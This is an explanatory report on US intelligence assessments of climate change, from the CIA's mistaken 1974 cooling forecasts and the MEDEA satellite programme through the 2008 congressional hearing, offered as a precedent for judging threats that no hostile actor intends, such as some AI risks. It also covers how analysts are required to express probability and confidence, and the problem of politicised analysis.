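# US intelligence assessments of climate change as a precedent for judging threats that have no hostile actor

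## How US intelligence judges threats, and what changes when there is no enemy

US intelligence agencies have studied climate change on and off since the 1970s. In 1974 the CIA mistakenly warned of a cooling world. In 2008 and 2021 the agencies jointly assessed what warming would mean for national security, but in 2025 and 2026 they left climate change out of their annual public threat report. The subject has always been an awkward fit because the agencies exist mainly to judge what foreign adversaries can and intend to do, and nobody intends climate change. Open science also describes it better than any secret source, and American politicians dispute how much it matters. Dangers that no actor intends, such as climate change, natural pandemics and technological accidents, are non-adversary threats. Some of the harms people fear from advanced AI are also of this kind, which makes the climate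 record a useful precedent.

### The institutions and their documents

The Intelligence Community (IC) consists of the 18 US government agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. The CIA is the best known, but several of the largest belong to the Pentagon. Until 2004 the CIA's director also loosely coordinated the others. The attacks of 11 September 2001 discredited that arrangement, because CIA and FBI officers had met that summer without being sure what they could tell each other. Congress then created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI), with a separate office (ODNI), to head the whole community. The DNI is the president's principal adviser on intelligence but does not run the other agencies or fully control their budgets (Treverton, 2026, *Why the director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty*).

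Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has held the post since the summer of 2026. In October President Trump also made him the White House's "AI czar", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He therefore heads both the agencies that would assess dangers from AI and a White House group whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI.

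The National Intelligence Council (NIC), part of ODNI, writes assessments on behalf of the whole IC. It dates from 1979, according to ODNI's *Who We Are*, and its senior experts, the national intelligence officers, each cover a region or a subject. According to Treverton, who chaired the council from 2014 to 2017, a president who wants the CIA's opinion can ask the CIA, but a question about what the whole community thinks goes to the NIC. The responsible officer then calls in colleagues from the other agencies, who argue until they have an answer and record where agencies still disagree. When the request is urgent, this takes a few hours. In Treverton's last year the council produced about 700 analyses, about 400 of which answered questions from the national security adviser or one of the deputies.

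The council's most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a judgment the agencies reach jointly. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how one is drafted. Officials first circulate terms of reference, which define the main issues and assign the drafting. One or more analysts write a text, and senior officials from all the agencies then review it, which can take months. The readers are the president, senior policy officials and members of Congress, and most estimates stay secret. Presidents and their advisers order most of them, though Congress occasionally requests one. The president ordered the 2021 estimate on climate change, and ODNI published it (ODNI 2021).

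A National Intelligence Assessment (NIA) comes from the same council and goes to the same readers, but Whitelaw (2008) calls it "a more speculative document" in *Classified National Intelligence Assessment on Climate Change Presented Today*. The council chose this form for climate in 2008. The idea for a climate assessment came from a 2006 internal review of intelligence priorities, and the project grew after members of Congress drafted language asking for it.

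Far more people see the Annual Threat Assessment, the DNI's yearly public report to Congress. A law passed in 2020 requires it, so nobody has to request it. The NIC prepares it with the other agencies. The 2026 edition concentrates on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). That horizon suits an enemy massing troops much better than a slow danger. The two big climate assessments covered the next 22 and 19 years.

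### Capability, intent and what is missing

Analysts usually divide a threat into capability, which is what an actor can do, and intent, which is what it wants to do. Either alone is a weak reason for alarm. The 2026 threat assessment considers both for China and Taiwan. The IC judged that the Chinese military was probably making steady but uneven progress on the forces it would use to seize the island, but that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. Capability and intent also require different evidence. Analysts can count landing ships in satellite images, but a decision to use them may exist only in a few people's thoughts and conversations, which much espionage tries to uncover.

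When a threat has no adversary, there is no intent to assess. Nobody plans a drought, so no human source can report when the next one will start. Warning has to come from measurements and models. Analysts need to know how likely the physical event is and how badly a given country would cope with it instead. Climate scientists and development economists are better placed than spies to answer these questions.

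Deterrence also doesn't work on a threat like changing rainfall, which has no adversary behind it. According to the 2026 assessment, Beijing almost certainly weighs, among other things, whether the United States would intervene on Taiwan's behalf, so American policy can affect that threat by influencing Beijing's decisions. Policymakers who read a climate assessment can instead cut emissions, prepare for damage or help other countries prepare. These are mostly matters of energy policy, budgets and foreign aid, and intelligence officers try hard not to appear to give advice on them.

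Secret information is also much less useful when a threat has no hostile actor. Fingar (2008), in *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*, told Congress as chairman of the National Intelligence Council that the intelligence community did no climate research and had depended on open sources and outside experts. Such an assessment needs a scientific baseline, meaning outside findings that the analysts accept without re-examining. This is sensible, since evaluating oceanography is not the CIA's job, but it means the assessment's conclusions depend on the baseline being right. When a sceptical congressman asked what would happen to the assessment if the projections proved wrong, Fingar answered, "If that is wrong, then what follows is wrong" (House of Representatives, *National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*, 2010).

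The agencies can add knowledge of how governments and populations behave under strain, and some of their traditional methods apply here. The National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021) includes the judgment that some countries were using emissions pledges to hide a lack of seriousness. That judgment concerns the intentions of states reacting to climate change, which secret sources can help uncover.

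The last difficulty is that some of the causes may be domestic. The same estimate lists the United States as the world's second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases. Yet estimates cover foreign developments, and this one expressly left out effects on the American homeland and on military facilities. That restriction matters little for a foreign missile programme, because the missile and the people who ordered it are both abroad, but for climate change it leaves out part of the cause and part of the damage. Analysts who filled the gap would be judging American industry and law, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to do.

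This is partly a result of how the agencies developed. In the Harvard Gazette's *how climate change will impact national security* (2021), the intelligence historian Calder Walton argued that they still worked within bureaucracies built in the postwar years, and that global problems called for intelligence that countries share. The agencies' ordinary documents do cover dangers without an enemy, but often in connection with one. The 2026 threat assessment, for instance, mentions the accidental release of pathogens in a passage about foreign states' weapons programmes.

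### Words for probability and words for confidence

Whatever the subject, analysts have to express their uncertainty in the same official vocabulary. It owes a lot to a famous failure. In 2002 an NIE on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction helped make the case for war, and two years later a Senate committee found that most of its major key judgments (the headline conclusions of such a document) were overstated or went beyond the underlying reporting, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* recounts. Congress responded by requiring checks on how analysts convey doubt. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who state a likelihood must choose from two parallel sets of terms, and preferably not mix them:

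| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analytic confidence is a separate scale, normally high, moderate or low. It measures how well supported a judgment is, based on how many sources there are, how reliable they are, how well the analysts understand the topic and how sound the reasoning is. A coin toss and a football match between two unknown teams can both have a 50 percent chance of going one way. An analyst would have high confidence in the figure for the coin but low confidence in the figure for the match, because news of an injured goalkeeper could change the second estimate.

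Suppose analysts think two neighbouring states will probably fight over a shared river by 2040, but know little about either government's plans. They could not write "likely, with low confidence", because the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They would have to write something like "Armed conflict over the river is likely by 2040. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have little reporting on how either government is preparing for drought." The first sentence means a probability between 55 and 80 percent. The second means that the estimate rests on thin evidence and could change a lot, in either direction, when better evidence arrives. A hurried reader may well misread it as "probably not".

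The scheme has two weaknesses that matter for non-adversary threats. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains IC staff, point out that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies apply them inconsistently. The probability scale is also coarse at the low end, where catastrophes tend to fall. One phrase covers everything from 1 to 5 percent, and no term covers anything below 1 percent. This hardly matters for a border skirmish, but for an event that could kill millions, the difference between one chance in twenty and one in a thousand could decide whether a government acts. The directive tells analysts to examine alternatives when an improbable event would have a large impact, but it gives them no more precise terms for low probabilities.

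Assessing climate change also involves different levels of confidence within a single assessment. In 2021 the NIC adopted federal scientists' high confidence in global temperature projections, but it had only low to moderate confidence in its judgments about how the effects would change American security, because those depended on how people would respond.

### Politicization

This vocabulary is of little use if someone changes an assessment to please a reader. Politicization means changing, suppressing or ordering intelligence analysis to suit a policy or a political interest. Treverton describes it as tailoring an assessment to what a policymaker would like to hear, and thinks it is worse when someone pressures analysts to do it. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape their work for any agenda or policy viewpoint, and an ombuds inside ODNI hears complaints in confidence. Still, Treverton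 thinks a lot depends on the director, who sets the tone. This was a concern in June 2026, when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official with no background in national security, as acting DNI. O'Neill, a former CIA official, argued in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026) that the choice suggested ODNI might be taking on a more political function. DiMolfetta reported in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director* (2026) that Pulte cut the office's staff before Clayton replaced him.

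Changing a judgment is the crudest form of political interference and the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the drafts can compare the two texts. At the 2008 hearing, Fingar's testimony included the claim that policies against climate change might affect US security even more than climate change itself. Edward Markey, the Democratic chairman, had read the secret assessment. He said the idea was not in it and accused the Bush administration of inserting it. Fingar replied that the White House had played no part beyond a routine budget-office review, in which the office had not asked for changes to that passage.

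Suppression means keeping analysts' finished work from the people who ought to read it. The document still exists, so in principle it can be discovered. But secrecy is normal in intelligence work and often justified, and an official who withholds an embarrassing paper can give the same reasons as one who is protecting a source.

Choosing which questions analysts may ask leaves even less of a trace. Officials can stop requesting work on a subject or reassign the people who know about it, and every remaining judgment can still be honest. They can also order a study because its likely conclusion will help them. Yet elected leaders can legitimately set priorities. Analysts are scarce, voters elect the president but not the NIC, and *50 USC 4033b* requires the DNI to ensure that the council meets policymakers' needs. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the intelligence subcommittee, was making an ordinary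 argument about priorities, right or wrong, when he called the 2008 study a "dangerous diversion" of resources from terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

When a threat disappears from a report, an outsider has trouble telling whether it was sincerely ranked lower or dropped because it was awkward. Directive 203 doesn't help much, because it requires analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from earlier published ones, and a report that omits the subject contains no judgment to explain. Better evidence is whether officials gave a reason, whether the danger had shrunk, and whether analysts who wanted to keep writing about it still could.

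## 1974 to 2001: a mistaken cooling forecast and the opening of spy-satellite archives to scientists

The CIA's first studies of climate went wrong without anyone interfering with them. In August 1974 two of the agency's offices separately warned that the world might be entering a colder period that would bring famine and unrest. Temperatures stopped falling at about that time and have since risen far above their 1974 level. The analysts had relied heavily on one controversial scientist and mistaken his forecast for the view of his field. In the 1990s the CIA tried a different role, giving scientists access to pictures from its spy satellites.

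### Two studies about food

Worry about grain supplies prompted both studies. In 1972 drought cut the Soviet harvest, India had a poor monsoon, and the United States sold the Soviet Union wheat equal to about 30 percent of a normal American crop. Food prices rose sharply. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, a drought that began in 1968 killed somewhere between 18,000 and 500,000 people. Naylor (2023) argues in *The Bryson synthesis* that none of these events first drew attention because of climate change. The American press treated the Soviet purchase as a scandal about a secret deal, and aid officials expected each year of the Sahel drought to be the last.

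The CIA's Office of Research and Development connected such events to a changing climate in *A Study of Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems*. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, reproduces the opening, in which the analysts wrote that the West's "leading climatologists have confirmed" a harmful global change. They cited a University of Wisconsin forecast that the climate was returning to that of about 1600 to 1850, part of what is usually called the Little Ice Age. They also estimated how many people each hectare of arable land could feed, in figures quoted in Intel Today's *CIA: “Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems”* (2017). If the average temperature fell by 1°C, Europe's figure would drop from three to a little over two, and China's from over seven to four.

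The CIA's *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate* (1974) came from another office, the Office of Political Research, and most of it has little to do with climate. Its analysts first assumed "normal" weather, the average of the previous three decades. Even under those conditions, they expected continued food shortages and occasional famine in poor countries, and growing dependence on the United States, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the world's net grain exports. They then considered a colder world, with a climate like that of the 19th century. Growing seasons would shorten in Canada, the Soviet Union and northern China, and the monsoon would fail more often in South Asia. Of the main grain regions, only the United States and Argentina would escape harm.

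With no enemy to assess, these analysts asked how cooling would shift power among states. They thought the United States might become more dominant than it had been just after the Second World War, because in bad years Washington would decide which hungry countries got food. In the worst case, powerful countries short of food would try to get grain any way they could, and mass migration, sometimes backed by armies, would become a real concern. The analysts called nuclear blackmail "not inconceivable", but thought it perhaps more likely that some government would try to warm the planet by melting the Arctic ice cap.

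### Reid Bryson's theory

Both studies drew on the work of Reid Bryson, who founded the University of Wisconsin's meteorology department and its Center for Climatic Research. The second has a six-page annex on his theory, which starts from the fact that dust in the atmosphere blocks sunlight. Volcanoes had been fairly quiet early in the century but became more active from the mid-1950s, and human activity was adding more dust. Bryson thought the resulting cooling had outweighed the warming from carbon dioxide released by burning fuel.

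For harvests, though, Bryson cared more about winds than temperature. Dust cools the poles more than the tropics, which increases the temperature difference between them. Carbon dioxide warms the surface but not the upper air, which increases the difference between low and high altitudes. Bryson held that both changes push a subtropical belt of high pressure towards the equator. That belt limits how far north the monsoon rains can travel, so when it moves south, the Sahel dries out. On this theory dust and carbon dioxide both reduce rainfall there, so he could tell politicians that the argument over whether the world would warm or cool missed the main point.

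Bryson made this case to a Senate hearing in October 1973. Hubert Humphrey, a former vice president, chaired the hearing and had spent much of it frustrated by economists who were less gloomy than he was. Bryson began with a graph of Iceland's temperatures over the past thousand years, in which the recent "normal" decades stood out as exceptionally warm. A similar graph appears in the second CIA study. Naylor points out that Bryson contradicted himself by predicting decades of cooling because past cold spells had lasted that long, but then explaining the cooling partly by pollution that had no precedent. When Humphrey asked whether other academics shared his views, Bryson avoided the question by replying that at most three small groups in the country, including his own, were studying how a changing climate would affect world agriculture. This gave the false impression that he had almost no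 rivals.

Bryson seems to have been sincere. Naylor's *Reid Bryson* (2021) traces his boldness to the Second World War, when he forecast weather in the Pacific and came to believe that naval commanders had ignored his warnings, including one about a typhoon that killed 790 sailors. In June 1974 his friend, the atmospheric scientist Stephen Schneider, told him that it was dangerous to make public forecasts on such an uncertain basis. Bryson answered that he had sworn to take that risk whenever a forecast might save a life. People whose job is to warn of attacks have a similar incentive, since missing one usually does far more harm than a false alarm. That may be a good reason to publicise an alarming forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more probable. The CIA needed someone less committed to the theory to judge how probable it was.

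### What other climatologists thought

*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) provides the best evidence on the science of the time. They searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 relevant to the climate of the coming decades or century, and sorted them into cooling, warming and neutral. The neutral papers include those that projected no change, weighed warming and cooling influences without choosing between them, or found too little evidence for a prediction. The middle row below counts only the papers in their list published by the end of 1974.

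| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1965–1979 | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Papers, 1965–1974 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Citations up to 1983, all papers | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |

The middle row is a fairer test of the CIA than the usually quoted totals for the whole period, because the agency's analysts in 1974 could not have read papers from 1978. In that row, warming papers are the largest group but not a majority. The citation counts also slightly overstate the warming papers' influence, because they run to 1983, when the argument was largely over. A careful reader in August 1974 would probably have reported that scientists disagreed, that more of them expected warming than cooling, and that many thought it too early to say. Naylor likewise finds that leading atmospheric scientists considered the climate too poorly understood for long-term forecasts. Even Bryson's own 1974 article in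 *Science* is in the neutral group.

The scientific consensus behind the analysts' forecast was about past temperatures. In 1963 the meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell used records from nearly 200 weather stations to show that the world had been cooling since the 1940s, and by the early 1970s scientists widely accepted this. When the CIA analysts wrote of a "growing consensus" that a cooling trend was under way, they were close to right about recent measurements, although later work showed that the cooling was mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. There was much less basis for expecting the trend to continue for decades, because that depended on its cause, which scientists did not agree on. Mitchell had told a symposium in 1968, with Bryson on the same panel, that dust and other particles could not account for the cooling he had measured.

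A forecast of warming was also available in Washington. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers had warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" climate change by 2000, as Peterson and colleagues recount. Carbon dioxide appears in the second CIA study only in the annex on Bryson's theory. The analysts had a harder job than their successors, who could take their scientific baseline from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body created in 1988 to review climate research for governments. But the CIA could have asked a dozen climatologists who disagreed with one another. In 1977, just after a severe American winter, researchers at the National Defense University surveyed 24 climatologists and found that as a group they leaned towards slight warming.

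### How the analysts handled their doubts

The second study is much more open about its uncertainty than its reputation suggests. A note under the key judgments states that the study is not an official CIA position. The CIA analysts called their discussion of a colder world "highly speculative" and warned that very able experts would disagree with some or many of their assumptions. They also recorded a dissent from a third office, the Office of Economic Research, which thought too little was known to justify discussing the possible harm. They ended by asking for a thorough investigation of how far the cooling might go, and admitted that nobody could yet calculate how it would affect crop yields. In the same month, however, their colleagues in the other office gave a figure for how many people per hectare a colder China could feed.

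The analysts were cautious, but they considered only normal weather, moderate cooling and severe cooling, never warming. They wrote that if the cooling continued for several decades there would "almost certainly" be an absolute shortage of food, but they gave no probability that it would continue. A hurried official could easily remember the shortage and forget that it depended on continued cooling. The analysts supported the cooling forecast with a remark from the British climatologist Hubert Lamb, who had found that 22 of the 27 forecasting methods he examined predicted cooling for the rest of the century. That count means little unless the methods are independent and have worked before, and they offered no evidence of either.

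The first study is weaker. According to The Black Vault's text, one of its two key questions was whether the CIA could depend on climatology to project the future accurately. That was the right question, but the study's opening sentence had already treated the change in climate as confirmed. Its sourcing was also hard to check. A member of a physics mailing list who worked through the study, in a thread titled *a mere 38 years ago*, found a bibliography but no references in the text. He guessed that the Wisconsin projections came from unpublished doctoral theses. He also noticed that the study relied less on global climate models, which were still basic, than on Wisconsin's statistical extrapolation from past records.

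The error appears to have done little harm at the time. Naylor found no evidence that the Nixon administration changed any economic policy because of arguments about climate, and in December 1974 the Department of Agriculture was publicly playing down the danger.

### The studies as ammunition

The studies did more damage decades later, when they were used as evidence against climate science. In December 2009 the blogger Maurizio Morabito, in *The CIA's 'global cooling' files* (2009), presented the first study in the British magazine *The Spectator* as a document "never made public before", although *The Weather Conspiracy: The Coming of the New Ice Age*, a $1.95 paperback listed in Publishers Weekly (1977), had reprinted two declassified CIA reports on the weather in full. He argued that the study's famines, refugees and talk of a "scientific consensus" matched modern warnings about warming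 almost word for word, and suggested that climatologists made theories to order. In the United States, National Review's *Cooler Heads At The CIA* repeated his view that the study would embarrass people alarmed about warming. Intel Today later presented it alongside the intelligence agencies' 2017 warnings about extreme weather and a Nobel laureate's attack on climate science.

The CIA's papers show only what some CIA analysts believed about scientists. They do not establish that scientists once agreed on cooling, so the argument that scientists were wrong then and may be wrong again about warming fails. Morabito knew of the survey by Peterson and colleagues and dismissed it in a sentence without disputing its counts. Their article includes a clearer example of the same tactic. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying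 the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next ice age. He left out the words placing that ice age some 20,000 years away, and the next sentence, which said human interference had possibly or even probably changed the outcome already. Senator James Inhofe then used the shortened quotation on the Senate floor.

Still, Morabito's comparison has some force against the CIA. The agency had announced a scientific consensus that did not exist, so a layman who remembered this had some reason to be wary when intelligence officers next told him what scientists thought. Bryson never accepted the case for global warming and became a prominent critic of it in the 1990s.

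### Satellite pictures and the MEDEA programme

When the CIA returned to environmental issues after the Cold War, it began with photographs it already had. In the 1960s and early 1970s, its CORONA satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites, airbases and submarine bases. Because the satellites flew north–south while the Earth turned beneath them, they also recorded polar ice, forests and deserts around the world. The pictures remained secret. *Inside the CIA's Decades-Long Climate "Spy" Campaign* (Santarsiero, 2025) describes how scientists later gained access to them.

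Al Gore, first as a senator and then as vice president, urged the CIA to see whether its secret data could help environmental research. The agency set up a task force, which concluded that the data could fill important gaps and that scientists could study them without exposing intelligence sources and methods. The task force grew into a programme called MEDEA. About 70 scientists received high-level security clearances and learned how the satellites' orbits, sensors and calibration worked, so they could evaluate which secret images the government could release. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of about 850,000 images from CORONA and two sister programmes. MEDEA also helped an American–Russian commission produce digital atlases of the Arctic from data both countries shared.

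This arrangement avoided the mistake of 1974 because the CIA supplied observations and left scientists to interpret them. A photograph of the ice edge in 1965 is useful whichever theory of climate turns out to be right, and it cannot be retaken. But a president could not learn from photographs alone what a changing climate would mean for American security. That analysis fell to the DCI Environmental Center, named after the Director of Central Intelligence, then the title of the CIA's head. Santarsiero credits MEDEA's success with leading to the centre, which published intelligence briefs on environmental subjects.

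Both bodies depended on political support, which Clinton's White House gave them, and both closed in 2001 under President George W. Bush. Senator Dianne Feinstein helped revive MEDEA in 2008 or 2009 (Santarsiero gives 2008 but places the revival under President Obama, who took office in January 2009), and it ended for good in 2015. One offshoot, the Global Fiducials Program, kept photographing a set of fixed places while MEDEA was closed, so the record has no gap. The program's images include Arctic sea ice, according to the National Security Archive, a non-profit group that campaigns for the release of government records.

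### The first estimates on unintended dangers

Meanwhile the National Intelligence Council had started to write formal estimates on harm that nobody intended. In its first estimate on an environmental subject, in January 1999, the council judged that over the next decade Russia would be unable to deal effectively with the results of Soviet and post-Soviet mismanagement, including polluted water, bad air and nuclear waste. Santarsiero notes that the estimate does not mention global warming. The subject was fairly comfortable for intelligence analysts because the pollution lay inside one country, a former enemy they had studied for decades, and the main question was how well its government would cope. In January 2000 the council issued an estimate on infectious disease, which crosses borders and which no single government could contain.

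## 2007 and 2008: the dispute over whether spies should assess climate change at all

In the spring of 2007, members of Congress asked the intelligence agencies for a formal estimate of how climate change would affect American security. House Republicans tried to block the request, arguing that the agencies should concentrate on finding terrorists and had no expertise in climate. They lost the vote, and the National Intelligence Council finished a classified assessment in June 2008. At a hearing that month, the two parties were still arguing over whether the intelligence agencies should have written it.

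### Who asked first

Several people can claim credit for the climate estimate. The council has the earliest claim, since its review of intelligence priorities dates from 2006. Thomas Fingar, then the council's chairman, recalled in a later speech at Stanford that members of Congress began pressing for an estimate in late 2006 and early 2007. Emptywheel's blog post *Thomas Fingar on the Politics of NIE/NIAs* quotes the speech at length.

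The public record starts in late March 2007, when Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. On 16 April the naval research centre CNA published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, with 11 retired generals and admirals as its advisers. The officers took no position on how much the climate was changing or whether people were causing it. One of them, Vice Admiral Paul Gaffney, later told Congress that they had compared the problem to the strategic threats of the Cold War, because disaster was not certain but would be so serious that the government had to plan for it.

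The phrase "threat multiplier", which became known through this study, means that climate change harms security mainly by worsening existing problems such as poverty and weak government. Silvestre Reyes, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, quoted the phrase on the House floor within a month, and a former British foreign secretary used it at the 2008 hearing. The officers also recommended that the intelligence agencies include climate change in a National Intelligence Estimate.

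More proposals followed in Congress. On 17 April a senator submitted an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2007), that called for an estimate based on the IPCC's mid-range projections. Later that month Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland Republican, introduced a House bill with the same aim. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote the letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell. In *Opening Statement of Chairwoman Anna G. Eshoo* (2008), she recalled writing it in April, after the CNA study appeared. By 4 May her committee had added language from the Markey–Bartlett bill to the yearly intelligence authorization bill, according to *Intelligence Bill Includes Markey-Bartlett Requirement for Assessment of Global Warming Threat* (2007), from Markey's office.

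McConnell replied to Eshoo on 9 May that it would be "entirely appropriate" for the council to prepare an assessment. He also hoped Congress would direct bodies with more climate expertise, such as the National Academy of Sciences, to help (Pincus 2007, *Intelligence Chief Backs Climate Study*).

By then the council had already started work. In the House debate of 10 May (Congressional Record, 2007), Reyes told members that the administration was drafting an assessment, and another Democrat said the bill would merely raise it to a formal estimate. The House passed the bill with the requirement in it. In the Senate, Dianne Feinstein and five colleagues from both parties got a similar provision into the committee's version, using suggestions from McConnell, according to Senator Whitehouse's office (2007). President Bush vetoed the final bill in March 2008 over its limits on CIA interrogations,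 so the requirement never bound the council. The House text had called for an estimate with unclassified key judgments, but the council wrote a less formal assessment and kept it classified.

The council therefore probably had the idea first, and Congress made it larger and harder to drop. Durbin and Hagel were the first members to act, with their Senate bill. Markey and Bartlett supplied the House text, and Eshoo got McConnell's agreement in writing.

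### "Bugs and bunnies"

Peter Hoekstra of Michigan, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, led the opposition. "Our job is to steal secrets," he told The Washington Times (2007). He said that the agencies had no special expertise in global warming and that studying it would take money from work on other threats. Mike Rogers, another Michigan Republican, told the House that an analyst or case officer needed five to seven years to reach full performance. He wanted those people looking for Osama bin Laden, and accused Democrats of assigning them to the "March of the Penguins". Two more Republicans said that 13 federal agencies were already studying climate change, with a budget request of nearly $7.4 billion for such work in 2008.

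Several opponents of the assessment borrowed the phrase "bugs and bunnies" from the memoirs of George Tenet, a former CIA director, who used it to describe the environmental work of the 1990s. Pincus pointed out that Tenet defended that work in the same book, on the grounds that environmental problems can lead to migration and civil war. Hoekstra went further and speculated that the agencies had missed clues before the attacks of 11 September because they were using their satellites to watch ice caps and schools of fish.

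The worry about diverting analysts was reasonable, but its importance depended on how many people the study would occupy, and neither side gave a number. Reyes said that senior intelligence officials had promised his staff the study would divert no resources, which is hard to take literally because someone had to spend time writing it. The complaint about duplication was weaker, because a NASA research programme may show that rainfall in Sudan is declining but not whether the government there would survive a long drought.

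Darrell Issa, a California Republican who believed that the Earth was warming, raised a more useful objection. He complained that the House text let the agencies choose their own climate projections. In committee, Republicans had asked for the bill to name a starting point, whether from the UN or another source. Without one, Issa expected a vague and expensive collection of worst cases. The Senate amendment of 17 April had already solved this problem by naming the IPCC's mid-range projections, and the council later relied mainly on them.

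The White House also opposed the requirement, but on different grounds. It called requiring an estimate by law "a harmful precedent" and wanted the executive branch and Congress to settle such requests through discussion.

Hoekstra's amendment to remove the provision failed by 185 votes to 229, according to Voteview's *110th Congress > House > Vote 336* (2007). All but 12 House Republicans supported the amendment, The Washington Times (2007) reported.

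### What analysts could add

In *U.S. intelligence tackles climate change*, Treverton, later the council's chairman, made the case for an intelligence role. He conceded that the agencies would only be consumers of climate science and could add nothing to the IPCC's work. But he argued that intelligence had never been only about secrets, because an analyst has to know what is public to judge what a secret is worth. In his made-up example, a spy secretly reports that France is sceptical of NATO, which anyone who reads French newspapers already knows.

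On this view, analysts contribute by working out what the science means for security and explaining it to officials who would otherwise ignore the subject. A Pentagon planner responsible for East Africa is unlikely to open an IPCC volume, but might well read a short paper on which governments there could fall after several failed harvests. Treverton also remembered that Swedish intelligence officers in the 1990s had thought broadly about security, listing renegade Russian army units, another Chernobyl and quarrels over Baltic fish among the possible dangers.

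This is a good argument for having somebody write the paper, but it doesn't establish who should write it. At the 2008 hearing, Hoekstra asked why the State Department, which has its own regional experts, could not have done it. Fingar answered only that Congress had asked his office. He could have said that the State Department has a stake in what an assessment concludes because it carries out foreign policy, whereas the council has no policy to defend.

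Hoekstra also asked whether anyone had tried to find out how Russia or African governments were planning for a warmer climate, and nobody had. He thought this was something the intelligence agencies could learn and open sources could not. Kent Butts, a professor at the Army War College, had reviewed drafts of the assessment and admired it. In *Testimony of Dr. Kent Hughes Butts* (2008), he noted that data were missing for many regions and that a government's capacity to adapt was difficult to discern, which made it a proper subject for intelligence research. A leading opponent and a supporter thus agreed on where spies might be useful, but the council's first attempt involved no secret collection. Hoekstra's fear of 2007 had therefore not come true, at least for spies and satellites.

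### The hearing of 25 June 2008

Markey and Eshoo co-chaired the hearing. Fingar summarised the classified assessment, and members of both parties tried to get him to say more than it supported.

According to the House of Representatives transcript, Issa described an ominous change in the weather that would cut food production within perhaps ten years, and asked Fingar whether this was roughly what the scientists had given him. Issa then revealed that the prediction came from 1975 and concerned global cooling. He argued that the analysts would have reported the same dangers from the opposite premise, and Fingar said he couldn't argue that it wasn't true. Fingar conceded too much, because the two predictions differed on where the harm would fall. In Issa's passage the wheat lands of Canada and Russia suffered most, while Fingar had just testified that warming would lengthen growing seasons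 in parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Either change could cause hunger, but in different countries, so officials would need to know which one to prepare for.

Republicans also seized on the council's low to moderate confidence in its judgments. Greg Walden of Oregon asked why anyone would publish judgments at that level of confidence. Hoekstra said it meant "you don't know", and Fingar agreed. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, the Energy Department's intelligence chief, later gave a better answer, that the agencies might have underestimated the threat as easily as overestimated it. Eshoo pointed out that the agencies had expressed high confidence about Iraq's weapons.

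Democrats pushed in the other direction. Markey asked whether warming could worsen the causes of terrorism. Fingar replied that logic suggested it would enlarge the pool of potential recruits. Asked about Somalia and Darfur, he said drought was only one cause of the conflict in Darfur, and he knew of no large-scale terrorist recruitment there. Markey nonetheless ended the hearing by announcing the "shocking conclusion" that the intelligence community believed global warming fostered terrorism. John Hall of New York listed recent floods, a tornado and a drought, and asked how confident the analysts were that such events fitted their forecast of more severe weather. Matt Burrows, who had helped draft the assessment, said he was not confident "on that level".

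The outside witnesses disagreed less about the role of intelligence than the members did. Margaret Beckett, the former British foreign secretary, said intelligence services could contribute most by analysing what problems other governments expected and how they would respond. She mentioned a fence that India was building along its border with Bangladesh as an example of what to watch. Gaffney wanted the agencies to search their archives for data that could help scientists make regional predictions, as the MEDEA programme had done in the 1990s. He argued that military planners had little use for global averages.

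Lee Lane of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, questioned the value of the whole approach. He accepted that climate change was a serious long-term problem, but thought that over the next 20 years it would only modestly worsen ecological troubles that poor countries would have anyway. He therefore thought aid against poverty would help more in the near term than cutting emissions. This is a fair challenge to the idea that climate change is a threat multiplier. If the multiplier is small, governments should put most of their effort into the threats it multiplies. But someone has to estimate its size in each country, which is a reason to do the assessment.

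Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes most climate regulation, asked for more intelligence work on climate, including on the security risks of climate policy. He said biofuel subsidies had contributed to high food prices in a year when riots broke out in more than 30 countries, and that tariffs on carbon-heavy goods could start a trade war with China. Fingar had already told members that the council planned to examine the effects of such policies.

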